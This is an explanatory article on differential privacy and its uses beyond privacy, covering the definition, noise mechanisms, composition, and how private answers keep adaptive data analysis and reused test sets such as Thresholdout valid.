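# Differential privacy beyond privacy: its use in data removal, test-set reuse, AI oversight and counterfactual reasoning

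## What does differential privacy guarantee, and why use it for anything other than privacy?

A computation that uses random noise has differential privacy (DP) if changing one record in its input changes the probability of any output by only a small factor, which the designer fixes in advance. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced DP in 2006 so that database holders could release findings about a population without exposing any one person in it. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn among the users of DP, along with the US government, which applied it to the 2020 census.

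Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence an output, whatever the record holds and whoever sees the output. Because the definition doesn't mention people or secrets, researchers have also used it to show that deleted training data has been removed from a machine-learning model, to keep a test set valid after many uses, to restrict what an AI model or its developers learn from the scores that judge it, and to let an agent reason about actions it will not take. Whether it works for these purposes depends on what counts as one record, who must be unable to detect that record, and whether the feared problem lies in one record or in many.

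### Neighbouring datasets, ε and δ

Exact statistics can expose a person even when each statistic looks harmless. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now calculate that the new employee earns $630,000 (26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000). Adding random noise to both averages would make this calculation unreliable, and differential privacy (DP) is a rule for how much noise is enough.

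The rule compares neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one unit. A unit is whatever the designer treats as one record, such as a person or a single survey answer. Under the "add/remove" convention, D′ has one unit more or one unit fewer than D. Under the "exchange" convention, the datasets are the same size but one unit has different contents. An exchange is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under add/remove implies a guarantee of 2ε under exchange.

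A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so with δ = 0 the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The probabilities come only from the noise inside M. The guarantee requires no assumptions about where the data came from, and it holds against an observer who has unlimited computing power and already knows every other record. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. A common strong target is ε ≤ 1, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, and a guarantee with ε in double digits is weak.

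The other number, δ, allows for rare failures and has to be very small. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper, shows why with the example of a computation that publishes each record in full with probability p. Changing one record alters the probability of any event by at most p, so this computation passes the test with ε = 0 and δ = p. But with 1,000 people and p = 1/1,000, it exposes one person per run on average. Practitioners therefore keep δ well below one divided by the number of records. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) suggests a millionth or less.

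### One person's answer among 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no question and 400 say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, changing one person's answer moves the average by 0.001. This is the average's sensitivity, the most it can change between neighbouring datasets, which under the exchange convention used here differ in one person's answer. Sensitivity depends on the quantity being calculated and the range of possible answers, not on the answers people actually gave.

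The Laplace mechanism releases

f(D) + Z, where Z has density (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b) and b = sensitivity/ε.

At ε = 1 the noise has scale b = 0.001. The released figure falls within 0.003 of the true average 95% of the time, so readers still learn that about 40% said yes. If the 1,000 people were a random sample from a large population, sampling alone would give the result a standard error of about 0.015, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

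Now let one person change a no to a yes, so that the true average becomes 0.401.

| Released figure | Probability with 400 yes | Probability with 401 yes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.399 | 81.6% | 93.2% | 1.14 |
| above 0.400 | 50.0% | 81.6% | 1.63 |
| above 0.401 | 18.4% | 50.0% | 2.72 |
| above 0.403 | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.72 |

The ratio's maximum is e ≈ 2.72. An observer who knew the other 999 answers, and who thought the last one equally likely to be yes or no, could become at most 73% sure of it. That is a noticeable shift, even though ε = 1 counts as a strong guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the maximum falls to 52.5%, but the noise grows tenfold and the 95% error becomes 0.03.

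Noise can also enter before anyone collects the data. In randomised response, a survey method from 1965, each person flips a coin in private, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads flips again to choose the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. This protects people even from the survey-taker, who can still correct for the coin flips and estimate the average. But with 1,000 respondents, the coin flips add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.027 to that estimate, roughly twenty times what the Laplace mechanism adds for nearly the same ε.

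### Many numbers at once, and choices

Laplace noise serves badly when one unit affects many outputs. Let the same 1,000 people answer 1,000 questions. One person can now move every average by 0.001, and the Laplace mechanism has to cover the sum of those changes, which is 1. Noise of scale 1 drowns any average between 0 and 1. The Gaussian mechanism measures the change as a straight-line distance instead (the square root of the sum of squares, here about 0.032) and releases

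f(D) + normal noise with standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · sensitivity/ε, for ε ≤ 1.

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 0.17 for each average. This is still a lot of noise, but much less than with the Laplace mechanism. In exchange, the data holder accepts a δ above zero.

Other tasks call for a choice, and noise on the inputs can ruin a choice. Fioretto and colleagues adapt a pricing example from a standard textbook. Three buyers will pay at most $1.00, $1.01 and $3.01 for an item, and the best single price is $3.01. A seller who adds noise to the buyers' limits and arrives at $3.02 sells nothing. The exponential mechanism leaves the options as they are and picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores:

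Pr[choose h] ∝ e^(ε · score(D, h) / (2 · sensitivity of the score)).

With probability 1 − β, the chosen option's score is within (2 · sensitivity/ε) · ln(number of options/β) of the best. For example, suppose someone uses this rule with ε = 1 to choose among 100 AI models by their accuracy on 1,000 test questions. The chosen model's accuracy will be within about 1.5 percentage points of the highest 95% of the time.

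### What happens after the release

Any calculation on the output that does not go back to the data keeps the same ε and δ, so post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. This is because every event about the calculation's result is also an event about the original output, and the inequality already covers all such events. For example, a model trained only on noisy labels has the same guarantee as the labels.

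Several releases from the same data do weaken it, at a known rate. This is composition. In the simplest version the ε values add up, so 1,000 analyses at ε = 0.01 cost ε = 10 in total. That sum is a worst case and a very unlikely one. Steinke points out that, with Laplace noise, an output reaches the worst case only if all k noise draws fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2^−k. Whoever accepts an extra failure allowance δ′ can ignore such outcomes and use the advanced composition bound:

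total ε = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2, total δ = kδ + δ′.

With δ′ at one in a million, the bound on total privacy loss for the 1,000 analyses falls from 10 to about 1.7. For a fixed total, the noise on each answer has to grow with √k rather than k, where k is the number of analyses.

Composition also holds when the analyses are adaptive, meaning that each question may depend on earlier answers. Whatever the first answer was, the second computation still satisfies its own bound, so the two factors multiply as before, even if the person asking is careless or hostile. Dwork and colleagues use this to define a budget. The data holder fixes a total ε, lets the analyst choose both the next question and its ε, and refuses any question that would exceed the total. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this adaptive choice of ε to advanced composition, with the same rate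 and constants, provided that someone sets the target in advance.

Group privacy is the guarantee that holds when several units change together. Changing k units one at a time turns D into a dataset that differs in k units, and each change weakens the bound by a factor of e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). With k = 10 and ε = 1 it is e^10, about 22,000, which for practical purposes is no protection. If ten people in the survey switch from no to yes, the average rises from 0.400 to 0.410, and the chance that the released figure exceeds 0.405 rises from 0.3% to 99.7%. The failure allowance δ also grows. For the same k and ε, a δ of one in a million becomes more than 1%.

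### One unit's contribution and what the units share

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) describes Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study harmed her, but her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, because the finding depends on what smokers generally have in common. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) accept that people know more about such a smoker after the study, but hold that the study did not leak the smoker's own information. DP compares the world in which a person took part with the world in which they did not, so it does not protect against harms that occur in both.

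This is a sensible place to draw the line for privacy, since a study that taught nobody anything about smokers would be pointless, but it can cause problems for other uses. Suppose 100 of the 400 people who said yes did so only because they misread a badly worded question. The correct figure is 0.30, but the Laplace mechanism reports 0.40, give or take about 0.003. It hides whether any particular respondent misread the question while still revealing the combined effect of all who did. Differential privacy treats this shared error, a mistake that many or most units have in common, exactly as it treats the link between smoking and cancer.

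A smaller ε does not solve this problem. To give those 100 people a group guarantee of ε = 1, the data holder would need ε = 0.01 for each person, and the released average could then easily be off by 0.3. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of records, the outputs for any two datasets of that size are nearly the same. Noise strong enough to hide whatever the records share would therefore leave no useful statistics to release.

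Protecting a larger unit sometimes helps. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* distinguishes a guarantee for each training example from a guarantee for each user, which covers all the examples one person contributed and is harder to achieve. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, go further and make a trade secret the unit to protect. In their example, a trading firm trains a coding assistant on its own code, where one confidential strategy may appear in many files. A guarantee for each file would give that strategy only group privacy. Ganesh and colleagues consider DP with the secret as the unit, but find it stricter than such a firm needs and instead bound the chance that anyone reconstructs the secret. By limiting how often each secret appears in training, they cut the necessary noise about eightfold.

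Their method requires someone to list the secrets beforehand and mark the files that contain them, which they call perhaps the hardest part in practice. This is even harder for an error shared across records. Often nobody knows the error is there, and if it affects every record, the unit to protect is the entire dataset, which leaves nothing to release.

### Stability and generalisation

DP is one of several stability conditions, which require that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The exact average is stable in the everyday sense, since one person among 1,000 moves it by at most 0.001. But this gives little protection when an observer can compare two releases and magnify the difference, as in the example of the company with the $630,000 newcomer. DP limits changes in the probabilities of outputs rather than in their numerical values, so there is no small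 difference to magnify, and the privacy loss from each further release is known.

One weaker condition on probabilities is a cap on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two datasets give to the same event. The computation that publishes a few random records in full satisfies a small cap. Steinke objects that a cap tight enough to exclude such bad algorithms also excludes all the good ones. Among the forms of stability, DP is the one that allows useful answers and still holds over long, adaptive sequences of questions.

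Stability matters well outside privacy because it bears on generalisation, which is whether a result found in a sample also holds for new data from the same source. DP provably implies generalisation, but the converse is false. Generalisation concerns average behaviour over the samples a source is likely to produce, whereas DP has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those with extreme outliers and those nobody will ever collect. For example, the exact average of 1,000 random answers generalises well, usually to within three percentage points of the population figure. But it doesn't satisfy DP for any finite ε, because it involves no randomness. If D and D′ have different averages, the average of D is output with probability one on D and zero on D′. A starker example is the support vector machine, a type of classifier that can consist partly of stored training examples.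 It may diagnose new patients accurately while containing the records of patients it was trained on.

### From people to other units

An early use of DP beyond privacy was to encourage honest reporting. McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed in 2007 that if one person's record changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, it changes that person's expected benefit by at most the same factor, for any non-negative measure of benefit. People then have little to gain from misreporting their data. The argument doesn't depend on anyone caring about privacy. It requires only that the output depend very little on some unit, in this case one person's report.

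The later uses keep the same inequality but change what its terms stand for. In the table, a holdout is data kept out of training and used only to check results. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score another model's answers. Certified unlearning removes training data with a proof that the resulting model is statistically close to one retrained without that data.

| Use | Dataset | One unit | Output | Who must not detect the unit |
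|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private statistics | Survey or medical records | One person | Noisy statistics | Anyone who reads them |
| Repeated analysis of one sample | A sample from a population | One sampled record | Answers to the analyst's questions | The analyst, who chooses the next question |
| Reuse of a holdout | The hidden test examples | One test example | Scores of submitted models | The developers who submit models |
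| Choice between models by a misalignment test | The test's cases | One case | A noisy score, or the model chosen | The developers or the training process that act on the result |
| Learning from human feedback | Human judgements of a model's answers | One preference label, or one rater | A reward model, and the model trained with it | The model in training, and anyone who uses it |
| Certified unlearning | The original training data | One example to remove | The model after removal | Anyone who inspects the model |
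| Reasoning about actions not taken | The agent's evidence about its situation | The agent's own choice | Predicted results of each action | The agent, while it compares the actions |

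## Why does a private analysis of data give conclusions that hold for new data?

A conclusion drawn from a sample fails on new data when the analyst has fitted it to quirks of the sampled records. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence what the analyst learns, which limits how closely the analyst's next question can fit the sample. Here the guarantee applies to each sampled record, and the analyst must not be able to detect whether a given record was included.

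In the standard setting, an analyst asks k questions about a population P, and a data holder has a sample S of n records drawn independently from P. Each question is a function q that gives every possible record a value between 0 and 1. The analyst wants the population average q(P), but the data holder can calculate only the sample average q(S). These questions, called statistical queries, cover means, correlations and the error rates of classifiers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of adaptive analysis, in which each question may depend on earlier answers.

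Exact averages work well if the analyst writes down all the questions before seeing any data. For one such question, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > τ ] ≤ 2e^(−2τ²n),

and asking k questions multiplies the chance of a failure by at most k. With 10,000 records and 10,000 questions, all the sample averages are within about 0.025 of the truth 95% of the time.

### Freedman's paradox

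In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated data in which no variable had any relation to the outcome. He kept the variables that looked significant, ran a regression on them with the same data, and got significant relationships.

A larger version shows how far off the result can be. Suppose that 10,000 records each have 10,000 yes/no attributes and a yes/no label, all independent coin flips. The analyst asks how often each attribute matches the label. The true match rate is 0.5 for every attribute, and the rates in the sample scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 500 attributes pass a significance test at the 5% level. The analyst builds a classifier that takes a majority vote among those 500, reversing the votes of those that match less than half the time, and asks how accurate it is.

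The classifier is right about 70% of the time on the sample, with a usual 95% confidence interval of 69% to 71%, but it is right only 50% of the time on new records. Each chosen attribute, reversed where necessary, matches the label in about 51% of the sample, and combining 500 of them raises the accuracy on the sample to about 70%. The interval is wrong because its formula is valid only for a classifier that was fixed before the sample was drawn.

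Standard corrections for multiple testing don't help much, because they would have to cover every classifier the analyst might have built from different data. Each of the 10,000 attributes can be kept, reversed or dropped, so there are 3^10,000 possible classifiers. Textbooks recommend fresh data for each new question, but splitting 10,000 records among 10,000 questions leaves only one record for each.

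### Swapping one record

Suppose the analyst sees only differentially private answers. The analyst computes the next question from those answers, so by post-processing the choice of question is also differentially private, whatever method the analyst uses. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the data holder and the analyst as one randomised computation that takes in S and outputs a question q.

Take any record xᵢ in S and replace it with a fresh record from the population. Call the new sample S′, and let q′ be the question that the same computation produces from S′. The two samples differ in one record, so (ε, δ)-DP gives

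E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[q′(xᵢ)] + δ.

But xᵢ is not in S′. For the question q′ it is simply a new record from the population, and so E[q′(xᵢ)] = E[q′(P)]. The samples S and S′ have the same distribution, which means that q and q′ do as well, and E[q′(P)] = E[q(P)]. Averaging over all n records gives

E[q(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[q(P)] + δ.

Since q(P) is at most 1, the sample average exceeds the population average by at most e^ε − 1 + δ in expectation. The same argument applied to 1 − q bounds the gap in the other direction. At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the bound is about 0.105.

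In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) give this proof and trace the observation to Frank McSherry, in 2008 or earlier. They also point out that the argument is useful even when the data are not about people.

The proof shows why DP can address overfitting but not the badly worded survey question. The expected gap between sample and population is an average of n gaps, one for each record, and DP bounds each of them. DP does not correct bias in how the records were collected. If P, the source of the sample, leaves out part of the population that the analyst cares about, the conclusion can be wrong even though the theorem holds.

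Statisticians had long known that stable algorithms generalise, but under their older definitions, the stability of a method for answering questions did not necessarily extend to what an analyst did with the answers. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) identifies post-processing and composition as the two properties that make differential privacy useful for adaptive analysis.

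### From an expected gap to a guarantee for every answer

A bound on the expected gap is weak because large errors in opposite directions can cancel, and because an analyst with 10,000 questions needs all the answers to be right at once. Dwork and colleagues proved the first bound that holds with high probability. If a computation has δ = 0 and ε ≤ τ/2, and n is at least 12 ln(4/β)/τ², then with probability at least 1 − β, the question it outputs has a sample average within τ of its population average.

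Their version for δ > 0 is harder to satisfy, requiring a δ of about 10^−88 for τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Bassily and colleagues relaxed this requirement to a δ of the order of τβ, here a few thousandths, using a thought experiment. In it, about 1/β copies of the whole interaction run, each with its own sample, and an observer who knows the true population picks the worst question from all of them. If each interaction had a chance of β of producing a bad question, the observer would probably find one. But the observer's choice is post-processing, so it is differentially private, and a version of the swapping argument for many samples shows that the chosen question cannot have a large expected gap.

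Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a simpler proof with better constants. They imagine that, after the last question is answered, the dataset is drawn again from its posterior distribution, which is the distribution of possible datasets given the transcript of questions and answers. This leaves the joint probabilities of datasets and transcripts unchanged. Answers that were accurate on the original sample must therefore be accurate on the redrawn one, which is possible only if they are close to the posterior average.

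DP then ties the posterior average to the population. By Bayes' rule, a transcript changes the probability that a sampled record equals x by the factor

Pr[transcript | record = x] / Pr[transcript],

and with δ = 0 this factor lies between e^−ε and e^ε. So the posterior average of any question is within e^ε − 1 of the population average.

Together the two steps give what the field calls a transfer theorem. Suppose that all the answers are within α of the sample averages, except with probability β, and that the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-DP. Then for any positive c and d, all the answers are within

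α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, except with probability β/c + δ/d. A data holder therefore has two things to check, accuracy on the sample and privacy, and neither requires any knowledge of the population or of the analyst's methods.

### How much the noise helps

With the Gaussian mechanism, a larger noise standard deviation σ makes the answers less accurate on the sample but lowers the total ε, which is roughly √k/(nσ) for k answers. The sum of the two errors, σ + √k/(nσ), is smallest when σ = k^(1/4)/√n. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compares this rate with the rates for exact averages. The last column gives these rates for 10,000 questions about 10,000 records, ignoring constants.

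| Questions and answers | Order of the largest error | n = k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | √(log k / n) | 0.03 |
| Adaptive questions, averages with Gaussian noise | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.1 |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | √(k / n) | 1, so no useful bound |

The last row assumes that the data holder rounds the averages. Liu and colleagues note that without rounding, the answer to even a second question can be badly wrong for new data, because the digits of the first answer can encode the entire sample.

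The coin-flip example shows why noise helps. If the analyst uses all 10,000 attributes instead of only the significant ones, the majority vote is right on about 79% of the sample. Suppose the data holder now adds noise to every answer, with a standard deviation of 0.04, eight times the random variation already in the sample figures. The analyst can then barely tell which attributes to reverse, and the resulting classifier is right on about 54% of the sample. The reported accuracy also has noise of four percentage points, but it is still far closer than 79% to the true accuracy of 50%.

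Proved guarantees need much more data than these rates suggest. Suppose the analyst wants an error of at most 0.1 on all 10,000 answers with 95% confidence. If the questions are fixed in advance, 645 records are enough. If they are adaptive, the formula of Jung and colleagues for Gaussian noise requires about 930,000 records, and splitting the data into a fresh part for each question requires about 6.5 million. With 10,000 records, the same formula bounds the error only at about 1, which guarantees nothing, so the 0.1 in the table only indicates how the error scales. Earlier proofs gave even weaker guarantees. Jung and colleagues report that those proofs improved on splitting only for enormous datasets, and they give this as a major reason why the theory had had little effect on practice.

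### Short transcripts and max-information

Limiting the total length of the answers gives the same kind of guarantee without noise. If all the answers so far fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible transcripts, and so at most 2^b questions the analyst could ask next. These questions are all fixed before anyone draws the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, and the chance that any of their sample averages is far from the truth is at most 2^b times the bound for a single question. After 100 yes/no answers about 10,000 records, the next question's sample average is within 0.06 of the truth with 95% probability. After 10,000 yes/no answers, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.59, which is too wide to be useful.

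There can be far fewer possible transcripts than the number of answers suggests. Suppose the analyst can predict all but at most ten of 10,000 answers. A transcript is then a list of where those surprises came, so there are about 3 × 10^33 possible transcripts instead of 2^10,000. This makes the bound for all 10,000 questions about 0.07. Thresholdout and the Ladder, two methods for reusing a hidden test set, both benefit from surprises being rare.

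Short transcripts and DP are different properties. A one-bit answer to "Is Mary in the sample?" is as short as possible and completely reveals one record, while a private release may contain a million noisy numbers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, unified the two through a quantity that they call max-information. For a sample S and an output Y it is

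log₂ max Pr[S = s | Y = y] / Pr[S = s],

with the maximum over all samples s and outputs y. It measures how much more likely any sample can become once the analyst has seen the output. If the max-information is m bits, an error that has probability p for every question fixed in advance has probability at most 2^m · p for a question that the analyst chooses after seeing Y.

Both routes bound m if we ignore outcomes with a small total probability β. An output with 2^b possible values has a max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β) bits, because the values that are each less likely than β/2^b have a combined probability of at most β. For DP with δ = 0, changing all n records changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(εn), or 144 bits when ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000. When the records are independent, their influences mostly cancel, so the logarithm of the output's probability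 typically varies by about ε√n. This is 1 here, and the bound falls to a few bits.

Max-information adds up over adaptive steps, so an analyst can mix private steps with steps that have short outputs and still have a guarantee for the whole analysis. But the bounds that Dwork and colleagues proved for DP apply only when δ = 0, which excludes the Gaussian mechanism. For that mechanism, the guarantee comes from the transfer theorem.

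### Why efficient methods stop near n² questions

The error rate for Gaussian noise, k^(1/4)/√n, reaches 1 when k = n². Moritz Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke showed in 2014 and 2015 that no efficient method can do much better against every analyst and every population. Their proofs use an analyst who knows the population and wants the data holder to fail.

The attack depends on encryption. Every record in the population has its own secret key. The analyst sends each question as a list of encrypted values, one for each record in the population. The data holder can decrypt only the values for records in the sample, so its answers can depend only on the sample. After about n² answers, the analyst can work out which records the sample contains, and then asks a question whose value is 1 on those records and 0 everywhere else. The sample average is 1 and the population average is close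 to 0, but the data holder cannot detect the difference.

A data holder who could break the encryption would read the values for the whole population and answer correctly. The limit therefore depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Bassily and colleagues cite a sharper form of the result, which assumes that inverting these functions takes exponential time. Under that assumption, no method that runs in time polynomial in n and less than exponential in the number of attributes can achieve an error below 1/3 on many more than n² questions.

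A data holder with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many questions if the set of possible records is not too large. One such method keeps a weight for every possible record and adjusts the weights as questions come in. For records with 100 yes/no attributes, it needs about 10^30 weights.

Neither limit describes an ordinary analyst, who doesn't know the population and isn't trying to make the answers fail. How much developers overfit real benchmarks is an empirical question.

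### Whether the noise is necessary

Differential privacy requires randomness by definition, but for a decade it was unclear whether valid adaptive analysis also requires it. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proved that randomness is necessary when the analyst has unlimited computing power. Within about n log n questions, such an analyst can make any deterministic method err by more than 0.1 with 90% probability. An earlier version, from July 2026, covered only special cases, and the authors obtained the general proof using ChatGPT (Astra 6).

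The attack is simplest for a method whose answers depend only on a question's values on the sampled records. Let the population contain 20n records. The analyst knows the method, which has no randomness, and so can calculate its answer for every possible sample. The analyst sets aside the few records that most of the possible samples share, lines up the rest, and considers the questions "Is this record among the first j?", for every j from 0 to the end of the line. Accurate answers have to rise from about 0 to about 1 as j increases. But neighbouring questions differ in only one record, and only samples that contain that record can lead to a different answer. So for at least one of the questions, no single answer fits more than 90% of the possible samples.

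The analyst asks that question, and the reply eliminates at least a tenth of the possible samples. With n = 10,000, about 1.2 million such questions leave only the true sample. The analyst then compares two questions, one with the value 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere, the other with the value 1 everywhere. Both average 1 on the sample, so they receive the same answer, but the true average is at most 0.05 for the first and exactly 1 for the second. Noisy answers, by contrast, can remain valid for a number of questions on the order of n², or 100 million.

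Most of the work was extending this to methods that use the full text of a question. To do so, Cohen and colleagues hide the population inside a far larger set of possible records and fill in the question's values on the other records at random. They also show that a method with b random bits still fails by about n log n + b questions. Answering n² questions therefore takes on the order of n² random bits, and earlier work had shown that about this many are enough.

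The result matters less in practice. If pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic method can extract a few random bits from the sample, stretch them with such a generator, and again answer about n² questions from an analyst with limited computing power. In the general case, the attack also has to be built for one particular method, because a single attack that defeated every deterministic method would also defeat randomised ones.

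### Records that are not independent

The swapping argument replaces a record with a fresh one and treats the old record as new to the changed sample. This works only if the records are independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an extreme example where it fails. In one population, the sample is n copies of ½ half the time and n copies of 0 otherwise, so the population average is ¼. In another, the sample is n copies of ½ half the time and n copies of 1 otherwise, so the average is ¾. A data holder with n copies of ½ cannot tell which average is correct, even if the analyst asks only one question.

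To rule out such cases, researchers restrict the analyst to questions whose average on a fresh sample would almost certainly be close to the truth. This makes the problem trivial when the questions are fixed in advance. For adaptive questions, Rapoport and colleagues proved that no method that simply adds noise to the sample average can answer more than about n questions, whereas about n² can be answered when the records are independent. The gap remains even if the questions are restricted as tightly as independence would restrict them.

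In their construction, a sample of 10,000 records can consist of 100 different records, each repeated 100 times. DP for one record then gives each distinct record only group privacy with k = 100. The limit on the number of questions is also about 100² = 10,000, as one would expect from a sample of 100. Data with many near-duplicates, or many records from the same person, are closer to this case than to independent records.

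### What further assumptions gain

In the worst case, the analyst adapts after every answer, but many analyses adapt only a few times. The analysis of the coin-flip data asks 10,000 questions that do not depend on each other, then one that depends on all of them, so it has two rounds of adaptivity. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that r rounds require a sample of order r · log k/τ², and that their method can achieve this without knowing where the rounds begin. For two rounds, an analyst can use half the records for each. With n = k = 10,000, the error is then about 0.04, compared with 0.1 for Gaussian noise. If constants are ignored, Gaussian noise becomes the better choice after about ten rounds.

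Making this choice requires knowing the number of rounds, which is hard to count reliably by hand in a long program. Liu and colleagues built a tool, AdaptFun, that analyzes the program's code and calculates an upper limit on the number of rounds. It traces which questions depend on which earlier answers, including through loops and branches, and finds the longest chain. In their experiments, splitting the data gave the lowest error in a two-round analysis of 400 attributes, while Gaussian noise reduced the error in an analysis with 400 rounds. The tool counts only dependencies that are in the code, so it does not count the round added when a researcher looks at a result, changes the program and runs it again.

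Knowing something about the population can help more. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, assumes that the data holder can draw from a known reference distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in the reference. For example, λ = 1/2 for an experiment in which a known process generates the inputs and only the yes/no outcomes are unknown. Under this assumption, an efficient method can answer k adaptive questions with a sample that grows only with log k, so the number of questions can go far beyond the n² limit. This doesn't contradict the encryption attack, because the hardness results based on that attack apply to methods that must work for every population.

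Huh's method does not use DP. The data holder answers from a compact summary of the sample and corrects the summary only when its answer differs too much from the sample average. The number of corrections is at most of the order of 1/(λτ²), however many questions the analyst asks, so a short transcript of the corrections determines everything the analyst learned. The answers then hold for new data by the description-length argument. However, the required sample size grows with 1/τ⁴, compared with 1/τ² for Gaussian noise. At an accuracy of 0.1 and λ = 1/2, ignoring constants, the method needs less data than Gaussian noise only if the analyst asks more than roughly ten million questions.

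Checking a finished analysis takes much less data than carrying one out. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), an analyst publishes the result together with the answers to all k questions, and anyone with fresh data can test those answers. Because the questions are now fixed, the checker needs only on the order of log k/τ² records, while the analyst needed about √k/τ². For 10,000 questions and a tolerance τ of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality again gives 645 records. DP cannot prevent errors that come from sampling the wrong population, but someone with data from the right population can detect them if they changed any of the answers that the analysis relied on.

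## How can a hidden test set answer many questions and stay valid?

A developer who uses each holdout score to design the next model is an adaptive analyst. With noise on every score, a holdout of n records supports only about n² checks. Some methods support more because most checks give results the developer could have predicted. Those results reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so these methods only need to limit the number of surprising results.

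Dwork and colleagues proposed two methods for keeping a reused test set valid in 2015, Thresholdout and SparseValidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents one for competition leaderboards, and *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) presents one for scientists who test many hypotheses.

| Method | What the developer receives | What the developer does not learn | What has to stay rare |
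|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | The training average, or a noisy holdout average | The exact holdout average | Results that overfit the training set |
| SparseValidate | Yes or no to any test of the holdout | How clearly the test passed or failed | Failed tests |
| Generic Holdout | Pass or fail for each hypothesis | The p-value | Confirmed hypotheses |
| Ladder | The best score so far, rounded | The score of any model that does not clearly beat it | Clear improvements |

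### Thresholdout, step by step

The developer can explore the training set freely but reaches the holdout only through Thresholdout. A question again asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy. Whoever runs Thresholdout chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. At the start, the algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T. It then handles each question in this way:

1. If the budget is spent, it gives no answer.
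2. Otherwise, it calculates the gap between the training average and the holdout average. It compares this gap with the noisy threshold plus fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the gap is no larger than that, it returns the exact training average.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, takes one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

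The paper's introduction describes the last case as the training average plus noise, but the pseudocode and proof use the holdout average.

Suppose T = 0.04, σ = 0.002, the budget is 2, and the developer asks for the accuracy of four models. In the threshold column, the first noise term stays the same until Thresholdout detects an overfit, and the second is redrawn for every question.

| Model | Training average | Holdout average | Gap | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
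|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.010 | 0.040 + 0.003 − 0.006 = 0.037 | 0.810 | 2 |
| B | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 | 0.040 + 0.003 + 0.010 = 0.053 | 0.820 − 0.002 = 0.818 | 1 |
| C | 0.860 | 0.822 | 0.038 | 0.040 − 0.005 + 0.009 = 0.044 | 0.860 | 1 |
| D | 0.970 | 0.830 | 0.140 | 0.040 − 0.005 − 0.004 = 0.031 | 0.830 + 0.003 = 0.833 | 0 |

A fifth question would get no answer. The developer would also rank C above D, although D did better on the holdout. Thresholdout keeps each answer within a tolerance of the true value, and T largely determines that tolerance. It may still put two models in the wrong order if their scores differ by less than the tolerance.

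### Why agreement is almost free

If one holdout record changes, every gap moves by at most 1/n. Adding 1/n to the threshold noise would let every question that passed before pass again. These questions all share the same threshold noise, so one shift is enough for any number of them, and it changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)).

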